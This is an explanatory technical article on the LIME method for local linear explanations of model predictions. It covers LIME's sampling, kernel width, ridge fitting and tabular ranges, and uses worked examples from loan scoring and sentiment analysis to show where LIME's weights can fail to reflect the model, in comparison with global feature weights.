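# LIME's local linear explanations and how their faithfulness compares with global feature weights

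## What feature weights explain, and why they might need to be local

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) for people who have to decide whether to act on a prediction but cannot follow how the model reached it. The method alters the input many times, records the model's output for each version, and fits a small linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation. Each indicates how strongly one part of the input raised or lowered the output in this case.

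Other methods produce a single set of feature weights for the whole model, which is simpler and takes only one computation for all later predictions. Fitting new weights near each input, as LIME does, is worthwhile only if they describe the model's behaviour there better than the global weights do. This is an empirical question, and it is less settled than LIME's popularity would suggest.

### Explaining a refused loan

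Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network trained on past loans. The network takes in each applicant's income, existing debt, years in the current job and number of missed payments, and returns an estimated probability of repayment. Bank staff can submit any application and see its score, but they cannot read the reasons for that score from the network's thousands of internal parameters. This makes the network a *black-box model*, one whose outputs people can obtain without reading its workings directly. The *query* is the single input whose prediction someone wants to explain, in this case one refused application.

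US law requires a creditor that turns down an applicant to send an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons", and those reasons have to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. A lender with a black-box model therefore needs a way to get reasons out of it. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses this legal requirement as its case study.

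Feature weights are a common answer. A *feature weight* is a number for how much an input feature matters to the model's output. The simplest kind is a slope, i.e. the change in the output when the feature goes up by one unit. If one more missed payment would lower the applicant's score by 0.12, the slope is −0.12. The sign gives the direction of the effect, and methods that care only about its strength drop the sign and keep the absolute value. (Comparing missed payments with dollars of debt also requires a common scale, since one unit of each is not the same size of step.)

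One way to obtain weights is to build a *surrogate*, a simple model trained to imitate the outputs of the black-box model. For the bank, this could be a linear formula that multiplies each of the four features by a coefficient and adds the results. The surrogate is trained on the network's scores, not on whether past borrowers repaid, so its coefficients describe the network, including the network's mistakes.

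Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism", and it reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen. LIME's explanation of one prediction put weight on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those came from the atheism group. The weights reveal nothing about religion, but they are useful for judging the classifier, because a model that relies on such words will do poorly on text from other sources. This one scored only 57.3% on a new collection of religious and atheist web pages.

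*Global feature weights* are a single set used for every input, while *local feature weights* are set separately for each query. Keane and Kenny (2019), in *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, point out that global weighting treats all regions of the input space as alike. For the bank, a global weight might show that missed payments matter most across all applicants, but this is of little use to an applicant with a spotless payment record and a large debt.

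### Surrogate fit, faithfulness and stability

An explanation can do well by one standard and badly by another, so it helps to keep the standards apart from the start.

*Surrogate fit* is how closely the surrogate's outputs match the black-box model's on the *perturbed samples*, the altered inputs that LIME generates. Researchers often give it as R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(f − g)² / Σ(f − f̄)²

Here f is the black-box model's output for a sample, g is the surrogate's output for it, and f̄ is the average of f over all samples. R² is 1 when the surrogate matches the model perfectly and 0 when it does no better than always predicting the average. The weighted version of R² gives more weight to samples close to the query.

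*Faithfulness* is how well the feature weights reflect what the black-box model uses. *Stability* is how little the explanation changes when someone reruns LIME or alters the query slightly.

Many papers use "fidelity" to mean surrogate fit, and many others use it to mean faithfulness. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, define fidelity as the surrogate's R² on perturbed samples. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025) defines fidelity, which it also calls faithfulness, as agreement with the mechanisms behind the model's prediction. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) measures fidelity by removing the features that LIME ranks highest and checking how far the prediction moves, without measuring the surrogate's fit. The original LIME paper uses "faithful" in both senses. Ribeiro and colleagues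 call the surrogate's error on the samples a measure of how unfaithful it is, and later test faithfulness by counting how many of the truly important features LIME recovers.

The difference matters because a surrogate can fit well and still give weight to the wrong features. If the bank's network uses only the applicant's debt, but monthly repayments are exactly proportional to debt in every perturbed sample, a surrogate that puts all its weight on repayments can match the network perfectly, with an R² of 1. The resulting notice would then list repayments as the reason for the decision, even though the network doesn't use them.

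*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studies when one language model can stand in for another. It measures agreement on outputs separately from agreement on which inputs drive them, since a pair of models can score high on one and low on the other. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), LIME had the smaller average error over the neighbourhood of the query, including on new samples. The ranking reversed when the test covered only the part of the neighbourhood defined by the explanation's own chosen features, which is where a user would apply the explanation.

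Stability does not prove faithfulness either. A method that gave every applicant the same list of reasons would be perfectly stable. Global weights are stable in this way by construction, so their stability should not count as evidence that they are right.

### The argument for local weights

A model with two features is enough to show what a single set of weights can miss. Let the black-box model be f = x1·x2, where x1 is any number and x2 is either −1 or +1, each equally often. Holding x2 fixed, the slope of x1 is simply x2:

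| | Inputs with x2 = +1 | Inputs with x2 = −1 | Average over all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed slope of x1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Absolute slope of x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Changing x1 changes the output for every input, but the average signed weight is 0, which would normally mean that the model ignores x1. The average absolute weight is 1, which gives the correct strength but not the direction, so an applicant can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower x1. A local weight of +1 or −1 gives both the strength and the direction for a single case.

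A surrogate fitted to all the inputs has the same problem. If x1 averages zero and is independent of x2, the best linear formula for f has coefficients of zero throughout and an R² of 0. Fitted only to inputs with x2 = +1, the formula becomes f = x1 and R² is 1. A local fit must therefore give more total weight to samples that keep the query's value of x2 than to those that flip it. If the perturbed samples flip x2 half the time and all count equally, the opposite slopes cancel and the weight on x1 is again zero.

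The example works because the features interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Curvature has a similar result, since a feature may raise the output up to some point and lower it after that. Without interactions or curvature, the slopes are the same everywhere, as in f = 2·x1 + 3·x2, where they are always 2 and 3, so a local method can at best reproduce the global weights.

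Statisticians had seen this problem in plots before LIME existed. A partial dependence plot shows how a model's average output changes as one feature varies. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, observed that strong interactions can make this average curve misleading, and proposed drawing a separate curve for each individual. Curves that cross, rather than run parallel, show that the feature's effect differs between individuals. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) gives an example in which predicted risk rose sharply between two types of chest pain for only some patients, but cautions that such differences between individuals may come from noise, overfitting or limited data.

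### Fewer samples to learn from

That caution applies to local weights in general. Unlike a global weight, which draws on every available input, a local weight has to come from the few that resemble the query. Atkeson, Moore and Schaal (1997), in *Locally Weighted Learning*, surveyed methods that wait for a query and then fit a simple model to the data around it. They recommend the approach where no single simple model fits all the data well, and list "locally inadequate amounts of training data" among the difficulties that any practical version must handle.

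In ordinary linear regression with one feature, the variance of the estimated slope is σ² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outputs and x̄ is the average of the feature values xᵢ. If the data points are evenly spaced, halving the width of the neighbourhood removes half of them and reduces the average squared distance of the rest from x̄ to a quarter. The sum therefore falls to an eighth, and the variance of the slope grows eightfold.

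As the number of features grows, fewer past applications match the query exactly. With 10,000 past loan applications and ten yes-or-no features, each independent of the others and split evenly, only about ten applications (10,000 divided by 1,024) will share all ten values with the query.

LIME avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on stored data. It can have the black-box model score any number of invented applicants. But each score takes computing time, and samples far from the query add little because the fit gives more weight to close ones. Invented applicants can also be implausible, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job, and the model's score for such a person may reveal little about how it treats real applicants. A local weight therefore estimates the right quantity, but with more error than a global weight, which may precisely estimate an average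 that fits no individual applicant. Which is more accurate for a given query depends on how much the model's slopes differ between queries and how many useful samples lie near that query.

### Where local linear explanations came from

The comparison of global and local weights began before LIME, in a different field. Keane and Kenny trace it through what they call *twin-systems*. A twin-system pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbour retriever, a program that finds the most similar past cases using feature weights taken from the network. If the network predicts the price of a house, for example, the retriever shows similar houses and their sale prices. The weights determine which houses count as similar. If location has more weight than floor space, a smaller house in the same street is a better match than an equally large one across town.

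Starting in 1999, a group at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology compared four ways of extracting global weights from a trained network. One of them, sensitivity, sets a feature to zero and measures how much the prediction changes. According to Keane and Kenny, sensitivity and a measure called activity seemed to do best, though results varied between datasets. In *A local weighting method to the integration of neural network*, Park, Shin and colleagues (2001) noted that their earlier weights were the same for every query and proposed local weights instead. The local weights improved case retrieval. However, they came from a network trained specifically to produce weights, so the technique could not explain a network that was already making predictions.

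Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, computed feature weights that describe a black-box model around a single query. They were sceptical of attempts to imitate an entire model with one readable set of rules, and cited an earlier finding that such a readable model kept just 60% of the accuracy gains of the ensemble it was meant to explain. Their system alters one feature of the query at a time, adding noise to a number or swapping one category for another, and has the black-box model label each altered case. It then fits a linear regression in which cases closer to the query count for more. The coefficients become the feature weights, and their absolute values guide the search for a similar real case to show the user.

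Their test model was a neural network that predicts blood alcohol from a person's weight, gender, meal, number of drinks and time spent drinking. They used the rise and fall of blood alcohol after drinking to explain why distance weighting is needed. A straight line fitted to points on both sides of the peak has the wrong slope for either side, while a line fitted with more weight on nearby points comes close to the tangent at the query.

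For a man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes, all five features mattered, with the amount of alcohol first and the duration second. For a man who had drunk nothing, only the amount mattered. This is correct, because body weight cannot affect the alcohol level of someone who has not drunk any, and a global weight for body weight would have missed this difference. The evidence is still thin. The paper gives three worked examples, which its authors themselves judged convincing, but does not measure how local explanations compare with global weights. The authors had also added cases with zero units to the training data so that the network would learn this behaviour.

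For the model f = x1·x2 at a query with x2 = +1, altering one feature at a time makes the linear fit exact and gives x1 its correct weight of +1, because no altered case changes both features. LIME changes several features in the same sample, so interactions between them enter the data that its surrogate has to fit.

Nugent and Cunningham had built their system for numerical predictions from a short table of features. LIME extended local linear explanation to text and image classifiers by letting the explanation use different features from the model's inputs. A user can then see "this word is present" even where the model works with long lists of numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues also capped the number of features in an explanation and tested the explanations on human subjects.

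In *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning* (2019), Kenny and Keane describe LIME as a generalisation of a similar approach, and they used LIME's own code to run the Dublin method. Keane and Kenny note in their survey that the LIME paper does not cite that method. The paper does credit Baehrens and colleagues with a similar intuition about locality, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko with perturbing inputs to explain predictions. The survey also mentions that LIME's weights were not appreciably better than popular global weights when both were tested in twin-systems.

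## How LIME produces an explanation

LIME represents the query as a list of yes-or-no features and makes perturbed samples by switching some of them off at random. After the black-box model scores the samples, LIME gives more weight to those closest to the query, selects the features that the explanation will show, and finally fits the linear model.

LIME follows these steps for text, images and tables, but it alters each type of data differently, which affects what a coefficient means.

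### Choosing interpretable features

The yes-or-no features are called *interpretable features*. For a text, each one shows whether a particular word is present. For an image, it shows whether a particular superpixel, a patch of neighbouring pixels with similar colours, is present. For a table, it shows whether a value falls in the same range as the query's.

LIME represents a sentence of six different words as a row of six 1s, one for each word, whatever inputs the black-box model uses. An altered version of the sentence is a row of the same length, with a 0 for each word removed.

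For text, LIME's explanations can include only words that occur in the document. If a product review gets a low score because it lacks the word "recommend", no LIME weight can show the effect of that missing word.

### Drawing perturbed samples

To make a perturbed sample, LIME changes some of the 1s to 0s and converts the result back into an input the model accepts. The documentation in LIME's public code repository gives the example "I hate this movie", which yields samples such as "I hate movie", "I movie" and "I hate". In Ribeiro and colleagues' procedure, LIME first picks at random how many features to keep and then picks which ones.

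The black-box model scores every sample. For a classifier, the score is the probability of one class, and LIME explains each class separately. It can reuse the same samples for every class because the model returns all the class probabilities at once. The 2016 paper also allowed a yes-or-no output, but the LIME package's module for tabular data rejects classifiers that return only a label.

### The objective

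LIME's explanation of a query x is the solution to a minimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The symbols have the following meanings:

- ξ(x) is the explanation, and "argmin" means the g that makes the expression in brackets as small as possible.
- f is the black-box model.
- G is the set of simple models that can serve as explanations, and g is one of them. LIME uses linear models.
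- πₓ is the rule that gives each sample a weight according to its closeness to x.
- L is the surrogate's error on the samples, with close samples counting for more.
- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity.

The error L is a weighted sum of squares:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Each perturbed sample has two forms. The black-box model takes z, such as a sentence, and the surrogate takes z′, a row of zeros and ones. The surrogate's output is g(z′) = w·z′, the sum of the weights w of the features that are present. The package also fits an intercept, which is the surrogate's output when every feature is absent.

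The weight of a sample comes from an exponential kernel:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the query and the sample, and σ is the kernel width. The query has distance 0 and weight 1. A sample at distance σ has weight 0.37, and one at distance 2σ has weight 0.02, so σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. The public code takes the square root of this weight, which gives exp(−D²/(2σ²)) and raises the weight at distance σ to 0.61. The same σ therefore gives a wider neighbourhood in the code than in the paper's formula.

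### Selecting features and fitting the surrogate

The penalty Ω(g) in the 2016 paper is zero if the surrogate uses at most K features and infinite if it uses more, so K is a strict limit. Ribeiro and colleagues wanted explanations short enough for a person to take in, and they left the choice of K to the user.

Finding the best K features exactly would mean trying every combination, and a text of 100 different words has about 1.2 billion possible sets of six. The paper therefore uses an approximation called K-Lasso. Lasso is a form of regression that penalises the absolute size of the coefficients, which pushes many to exactly zero. As the penalty loosens, features enter the model one after another. LIME stops at K features and then refits their weights by ordinary least squares, without the penalty.

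The package still offers this method but no longer uses it by default. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the code starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that most improves the surrogate's fit. For longer explanations, it fits a model with all the features and keeps those with the largest absolute weights. The default length for text and tables is ten features, so the default settings use the second procedure.

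The final fit has also changed, and the package now uses ridge regression, which adds a penalty on the squared coefficients to the squared error. The Python function that does the fitting, scikit-learn's *Ridge*, minimises ‖y − Xw‖² + α‖w‖² according to its documentation, where y holds the model's outputs, X the rows of zeros and ones, w the coefficients, and α the strength of the penalty. LIME sets α to 1 and applies the sample weights to the squared errors. Ridge regression pulls all coefficients towards zero but does not remove any.

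With thousands of samples, this pull is usually too weak to notice, because the error term grows with the number of samples and the penalty does not. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, ran the table version 100 times on one query with 5,000 samples each. The coefficients looked the same with α = 1 as with no penalty, and they shrank visibly only when α reached 1,000.

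### "Not good", worked by hand

A two-word text is short enough to work through by hand. Suppose a sentiment model returns the probability that a text is positive, and the query is "not good". Keeping or deleting each word gives four possible samples, including the query itself. To keep the numbers simple, this example halves a sample's weight for each deleted word.

| Text | "not" present | "good" present | Model's output | Weight |
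|---|---|---|---|---|
| not good | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| good | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| not | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| (empty) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The surrogate has an intercept b, a weight n for "not" and a weight g for "good". With no penalty, least squares looks for the values that minimise

1·(0.2 − b − n − g)² + 0.5·(0.9 − b − g)² + 0.5·(0.3 − b − n)² + 0.25·(0.5 − b)²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each of the three unknowns is zero. This gives three equations:

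2.25b + 1.5n + 1.5g = 0.925

1.5b + 1.5n + g = 0.35

1.5b + n + 1.5g = 0.65

Subtracting the second equation from the third gives g = n + 0.6. Substituting this into the other two gives 2.25b + 3n = 0.025 and 1.5b + 2.5n = −0.25. Their solution is n = −0.533 and b = 0.722, so g = +0.067.

A user would see a long negative bar for "not" and a very short positive one for "good". They would naturally conclude that "not" made the score low and "good" raised it slightly.

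The reading is right about "not" but wrong about "good". Deleting "good" from "not good" raises the model's output from 0.2 to 0.3, so in this text the word lowers the score by 0.1. When "not" is absent, adding "good" raises the output from 0.5 to 0.9. The coefficient for "good" is a weighted average of these two effects. Samples that contain "not" have two thirds of the total weight (1.5 of 2.25), so the coefficient is ⅔ × (−0.1) + ⅓ × 0.4 = +0.067. A different kernel width would change these shares and could reverse the sign.

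For the four texts, in table order, the surrogate outputs 0.256, 0.789, 0.189 and 0.722. Its weighted R² is 0.84, which most people would consider a good fit. The errors remain because "not" and "good" interact.

The package would give different numbers for the same phrase. Its default kernel gives a text with one of the two words deleted a weight of 0.50, as in the hand calculation, but gives the empty text only 0.0003. Of the 5,000 samples, one is the full phrase, about 1,250 are "good", about 1,250 are "not", and about half are empty. The single-word samples therefore have nearly all the total weight, and the explanation's weights are about −0.38 for "not" and +0.22 for "good".

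That surrogate has a weighted R² of 0.999, but it outputs 0.52 for "not good", while the model outputs 0.2. The ridge penalty is partly responsible, since without it the weights would be −0.47 and +0.13. A two-word text is an extreme case because every altered sample has lost at least half of the text. Still, the example shows that a surrogate can fit the samples almost perfectly overall but fit the query poorly.

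### How the text version deletes words

By default, when LIME removes a word from a text, it removes every occurrence at once. Users can set it to treat each position separately, which makes sense for models that use word order. With this setting, LIME replaces each removed word with a placeholder so that the other words keep their positions.

For each sample, LIME deletes a random number of words from the text, with every number from one to all of the words equally likely. A text of 100 different words therefore gives about 50 samples with one word missing, about 50 with two missing, and so on up to about 50 empty texts.

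For text, the distance D is the cosine distance between the original's row of zeros and ones and the sample's row. If a sample keeps a share s of the distinct words, this distance is 1 − √s, which the code multiplies by 100 before applying the kernel. The distance therefore depends only on how many distinct words are missing. In "the film was not good", removing "not" changes the distance as much as removing "the", although only removing "not" reverses the meaning.

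The coefficients are on the scale of the model's output, so a user can read them as changes in probability. In an example from the LIME repository, a classifier assigns a newsgroup post to atheism with probability 0.58. The words "Host" and "NNTP" have weights of 0.14 and 0.11 towards atheism, so removing both should lower the probability to about 0.33. (The documentation gives 0.31, which is an arithmetic error.) A user can check this prediction by deleting the words and running the classifier again.

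### How the image version hides patches

For images, the software divides the picture into patches and hides some of them. In the 2016 paper, LIME greys out the hidden patches. The current code fills each one with its own average colour, unless the user picks a colour. The resulting pictures are less jarring, but a patch of clear blue sky looks almost the same when hidden, so its weight will be close to zero even if the model relies on the sky.

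For images, LIME's code hides each patch independently with probability one half. In a picture with 50 patches, a typical sample hides about 25, and the chance of hiding five or fewer is about two in a billion. The code always includes the original picture, but the other images used to fit the surrogate are roughly half hidden. The text version, by contrast, always produces some samples close to the query.

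Ribeiro and colleagues applied the image version of LIME to Inception, a Google image classifier. One picture contained a dog and an acoustic guitar, and Inception's top three classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). LIME explained each class separately, using ten patches for each. The explanation for the incorrect top class, electric guitar, highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both kinds of guitar and so makes the mistake understandable.

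### How the table version uses ranges

LIME replaces values in a table rather than deleting them, because most models need a number in every column. To do this, it needs training data, though not necessarily the data that trained the black-box model. According to a tutorial for the LIME package, the software computes statistics for each column, dividing numerical features into quartiles and counting how often each value of a categorical feature occurs.

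Suppose the quartile boundaries for debt in the bank's data are $5,000, $12,000 and $25,000, and the refused applicant owes $24,000. The interpretable feature is then "debt between $12,000 and $25,000". For each perturbed sample, LIME picks one of the four ranges at random, then draws an amount from a normal distribution that has the mean and spread of the training data in that range and is cut off at the range's boundaries. The interpretable feature is 1 if the range picked is the applicant's own and 0 otherwise. LIME does the same for income, years in the job and missed payments.

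The surrogate and the kernel use only these zeros and ones. With the default Euclidean distance, D² is the number of features whose range differs from the query's. A sample with a debt of $13,000 therefore counts as matching the applicant's $24,000, while one with $26,000 counts as different, even though it is much closer.

Garreau and von Luxburg point out that the applicant's exact values affect the explanation only through the ranges they fall in. Two applicants who share all four ranges get the same explanation, apart from random variation between runs. If one applicant's value crosses a boundary by a dollar, that applicant's explanation can be completely different.

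LIME also samples ranges from the whole population of applicants rather than around the query, and relies on the kernel weights alone to make the explanation local. With four features in quartiles, only one sample in 256 matches the applicant on all four, or about 20 out of 5,000. The package has an option to sample around the query, but it works only if the user also turns off the ranges.

LIME samples each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg note that the samples therefore don't preserve even strong correlations in the training data, which is why some of the sampled applicants are implausible.

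Their description differs from the code in one detail. In their description, LIME picks each range with equal probability, while the code picks a range as often as it occurs in the training data. The two are nearly the same for quartiles, since each usually holds about a quarter of the data, but they differ when many people share one value. If 60% of applicants have no missed payments and another 20% have one, the quartile boundaries are 0, 0 and 1. The code merges the two zeros, which leaves three ranges: none, one, and more than one. It then gives 60% of the samples no missed payments, whereas equal probabilities would give a third of them none.

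In the table version, a weight of −0.08 for "debt between $12,000 and $25,000" means that the surrogate's score is 0.08 lower for applicants inside this range than for those outside it, with the other features unchanged. The weight is not a slope, because applicants outside the range may have smaller or larger debts. The applicant therefore cannot tell from the weight whether paying off $2,000 would help, or even whether less debt is better than more.

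### Default settings and cost

For tabular data, the LIME package still splits numeric features into quartile ranges, draws 5,000 samples and fits a ridge regression by default. Its reference documentation and public code both give these settings.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | Word is present | Patch is visible | Value is in the query's range |
| Effect of switching it off | Deletes every occurrence | Fills the patch with its average colour | Puts the value in another range |
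| Features switched off per sample | From one to all, equally likely | About half | About three quarters, with quartiles |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | Cosine | Cosine | Euclidean |
| Features in the explanation | 10 | All patches, with 5 displayed | 10 |
| Final fit | Ridge, α = 1 | Ridge, α = 1 | Ridge, α = 1 |

How much computation an explanation takes depends mostly on the number of samples, because the black-box model has to score each one. Explaining one text or one table row takes 5,000 model calls, and explaining one image takes 1,000. These numbers don't depend on the size of the training data or the number of classes to explain. But each explanation needs its own calls, so explaining 10,000 refused applications would take the bank 50 million.

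Whether this is practical depends on how fast the model runs. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues reported that explaining a prediction with 5,000 samples took less than three seconds on a laptop for a random forest that combined 1,000 decision trees, while explaining one prediction of Inception took around ten minutes. Faster hardware shortens these times but doesn't change the number of calls to the model.

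### Limits that the authors conceded in 2016

Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that any choice of interpretable features and simple models has drawbacks. The features cannot represent some behaviour, such as that of their example model, which labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The tone covers the whole picture, so the presence or absence of individual patches cannot explain the label. More samples would not help, because the surrogate has no feature for colour tone.

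They also accepted that there may be no faithful linear surrogate, even close to the query, if the model is highly non-linear there. They proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed samples and showing users the estimate, so that they could treat a poor fit as a warning. However, this estimate measures surrogate fit, which can be high even when the weights are wrong.

The package only partly follows this advice. For every explanation, it computes and stores the weighted R² and the surrogate's output for the query. The standard display shows the model's prediction, the feature weights and the input, but not the R², so users have to know it exists and look it up.

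Other choices had little theory behind them. The paper used the same K for all explanations within an experiment and left other values to future work. It described LIME as "fairly robust to sampling noise" because of the weighting, but did not report how much explanations vary between runs. It left the right number of samples as an open question and used 15,000 per explanation in its simulated experiments, three times the package's default for text and tables.

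For tabular data, LIME still divides features into fixed ranges by default and draws each feature independently when it samples around a data point. The contributor notes in the LIME repository include requests for better alternatives to the ranges and for better sampling methods, such as drawing some features conditionally on others.

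## How wide LIME's neighbourhood is, and what its coefficients measure

The kernel width, which sets the size of the neighbourhood, can change the sign of a coefficient. In the "not good" example, each deleted word halved a sample's weight. Suppose instead that each deletion multiplies the weight by a number a between 0 and 1. Smaller values of a correspond to narrower kernels, and a = 1 weights all samples equally.

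The coefficient of "good" then averages the word's two effects, −0.1 with "not" present and +0.4 without it:

weight of "good" = (−0.1 + 0.4a) / (1 + a) = −0.1 + 0.5a / (1 + a)

| a | Weight of "not" | Weight of "good" | Weighted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.45 | +0.15 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | −0.53 | +0.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | −0.65 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| close to 0 | −0.70 | −0.10 | close to 1 |

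All of these rows are correct. With a narrow kernel, the coefficient is the effect of deleting "good" from this particular text, while with a = 1 it is the average effect of the word over texts with and without "not". A user who sees a single bar for "good" cannot tell which effect it shows. The R² doesn't help much, because most people would accept any of its values in the table.

### What a wide kernel measures in tables

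Garreau and von Luxburg worked out which values the coefficients of the table version settle on as the number of samples grows. Their analysis leaves out the ridge penalty, which hardly matters at the default settings. Garreau and von Luxburg show that with a very wide kernel, the coefficient of feature j tends to

βⱼ = p/(p − 1) · ( E[f | feature j in the query's range] − E[f] )

Here p is the number of ranges per feature, four by default. E[f] is the model's average output over all of LIME's samples, and the other expectation is its average output over the samples whose value of feature j falls in the same range as the query's.

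The formula compares two averages. When all samples count equally and the features vary independently, the least-squares coefficient of a yes-or-no feature is the average output where the feature is 1 minus the average output where it is 0. A share 1/p of the samples fall in the query's range, so multiplying the difference between the average inside that range and the overall average by p/(p − 1) gives the difference between the averages inside and outside it.

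Suppose the bank's network gives an average score of 0.54 to sampled applicants with a debt between $12,000 and $25,000, and 0.60 to all sampled applicants. The refused applicant's coefficient for this debt range is then 4/3 × (0.54 − 0.60) = −0.08. This equals the difference between the average scores inside and outside the range, 0.54 − 0.62.

The applicant's income, years in the job and missed payments do not appear in this calculation. In the limit of a wide kernel, every applicant in the same debt range gets the same weight for debt. Four features in quartiles give 256 possible combinations of ranges, but 16 weights would be enough to explain all of them. These weights are more detailed than one global weight per feature because they differ between ranges, but they cannot show how the effect of debt depends on income. Interactions of this kind were the main argument for local weights.

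For the model f = x1·x2, LIME with a wide kernel gives x1 a weight of zero for every query, just as a single linear surrogate fitted to the whole dataset does.

### The default width for tables is close to this limit

For a table with d features, the documentation of LIME gives the default kernel width as the square root of the number of columns times 0.75, or 0.75√d. The code of LIME computes the same value. A sample that differs from the query in every feature has D² = d, so its weight is

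exp(−d / (2 × 0.75² × d)) = exp(−0.889) = 0.41

The number of features cancels out, so every sample has at least 41% of the query's weight, however many columns the table has.

Published descriptions of the default disagree with each other, partly because √(0.75d) and 0.75√d are easy to confuse. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, and Visani (2023), in *Meaningful Insights*, both give the value in the code. The paper with the large-sample formula gives √(0.75d), while an earlier analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, has 0.75d. Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022), in *S-LIME*, report a fixed 0.75. For ten features, the four versions describe very different neighbourhoods:

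| Stated default | Width for ten features | Smallest possible weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75√d (the code) | 2.37 | 0.41 |
| √(0.75d) | 2.74 | 0.51 |
| 0.75d | 7.5 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.0001 |

Anyone who wants to repeat a published experiment should therefore look up the width in the code that produced it.

Default LIME draws its samples from the whole range of the data. Their weights can fall as low as 0.41, but most samples differ from the query in about three quarters of their features, so most weights are fairly similar. A quarter of the samples fall in the applicant's own debt range, and the default kernel raises their share of the total weight from 25% to 29% in a table with four features and to 27% in one with ten. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², is the number of equally weighted samples that would carry as much information. With ten features, it is about 4,900 for 5,000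 weighted samples.

At LIME's default width, columns that the model ignores make the explanation of the relevant ones more global. Take f = x1·x2 at a query with x2 = +1, where flipping x2 multiplies a sample's weight by a. The effect of x1 has the opposite sign in the flipped samples, so it partly cancels, leaving (1 − a)/(1 + a) of the local effect. With two features, a = 0.64, and LIME's weight for x1 is 22% of what it would be if x2 stayed at +1. Adding eight columns that the model ignores raises a to 0.91 and lowers the share to 4%.

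The kernel becomes worse at distinguishing near samples from far ones as the number of features grows. With 100 features split into quartiles, it hardly distinguishes them, because about 95% of the samples have a weight between 0.47 and 0.56. Visani ran LIME on a credit-scoring model with 100 features and got a long list of small, nearly equal coefficients, which Visani attributes to distances losing their meaning in high dimensions. This behaviour may also help explain why LIME did not clearly beat global feature weights in some tests.

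LIME's documentation gives a default kernel width of 25 for text and 0.25 for images, but these describe the same kernel because the text code multiplies distances by 100. A text that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, while an empty one has almost none, so the text kernel does separate near samples from far ones. For a picture with 50 patches, most weights lie between 0.28 and 0.73, and the neighbourhood consists of heavily altered pictures whatever the width.

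### Ranges limit what a narrower kernel can do

Reducing the kernel width helps with interactions, because it gives more weight to samples that match the query on the other features. It doesn't help with curvature as long as LIME divides the features into ranges. The kernel treats a debt of $26,000 and a debt of $200,000 as equally far from the applicant's range, so narrowing the kernel lowers the weight of both by the same factor and leaves their average unchanged.

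It follows that the width has no effect at all on an additive model, one that sums a separate function of each feature, apart from the ridge penalty and sampling noise. Garreau and von Luxburg give the coefficient for the simplest case, a linear model with slope λⱼ for feature j:

βⱼ = λⱼ · (mean of feature j in the query's range − average of its means in the other ranges)

This formula includes the slope but not the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg also prove, for models in general, that a feature the model ignores gets a weight of zero, up to sampling noise. Both facts are reassuring, but the formula multiplies the slope by a number that depends only on where the ranges lie, and this number can be zero.

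If a feature is spread uniformly from −10 to 10, dividing it into four equal ranges gives means of −7.5, −2.5, 2.5 and 7.5. A query at 1 falls in the third range, and the means of the other three average (−7.5 − 2.5 + 7.5)/3 = −0.83, so the weight is (2.5 + 0.83)λ = 3.33λ. With five equal ranges, the means are −8, −4, 0, 4 and 8. The same query falls in the middle range, whose mean is zero, and the other four means also average zero, so the weight is zero for any slope.

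Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed this by running LIME 100 times on a linear model with ten features. The weights were clearly different from zero with four ranges per feature, but all fell close to zero with five. The researchers object that changing the number of ranges should not erase meaningful features from an explanation.

The default of four ranges avoids exact cancellation when the data are symmetric, but financial data are usually skewed. Suppose the sampled debts in the bank's four ranges average $3,000, $8,000, $18,000 and $43,000. The applicant who owes $24,000 is in the third range, whose mean of $18,000 equals the average of the other three means. If the network's score falls by the same amount with every extra dollar of debt, LIME gives this applicant's debt a weight of zero. The notice would leave out debt, although paying some of it off would raise the score.

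The coefficient's sign can also mislead. With the uniform data and four ranges, a query at 0.1 gets a weight of +3.33λ and a query at −0.1 gets −3.33λ, even though the model's slope is the same at both points. The sign changes because the coefficient measures whether the query's range lies, on average, above or below the rest of the data.

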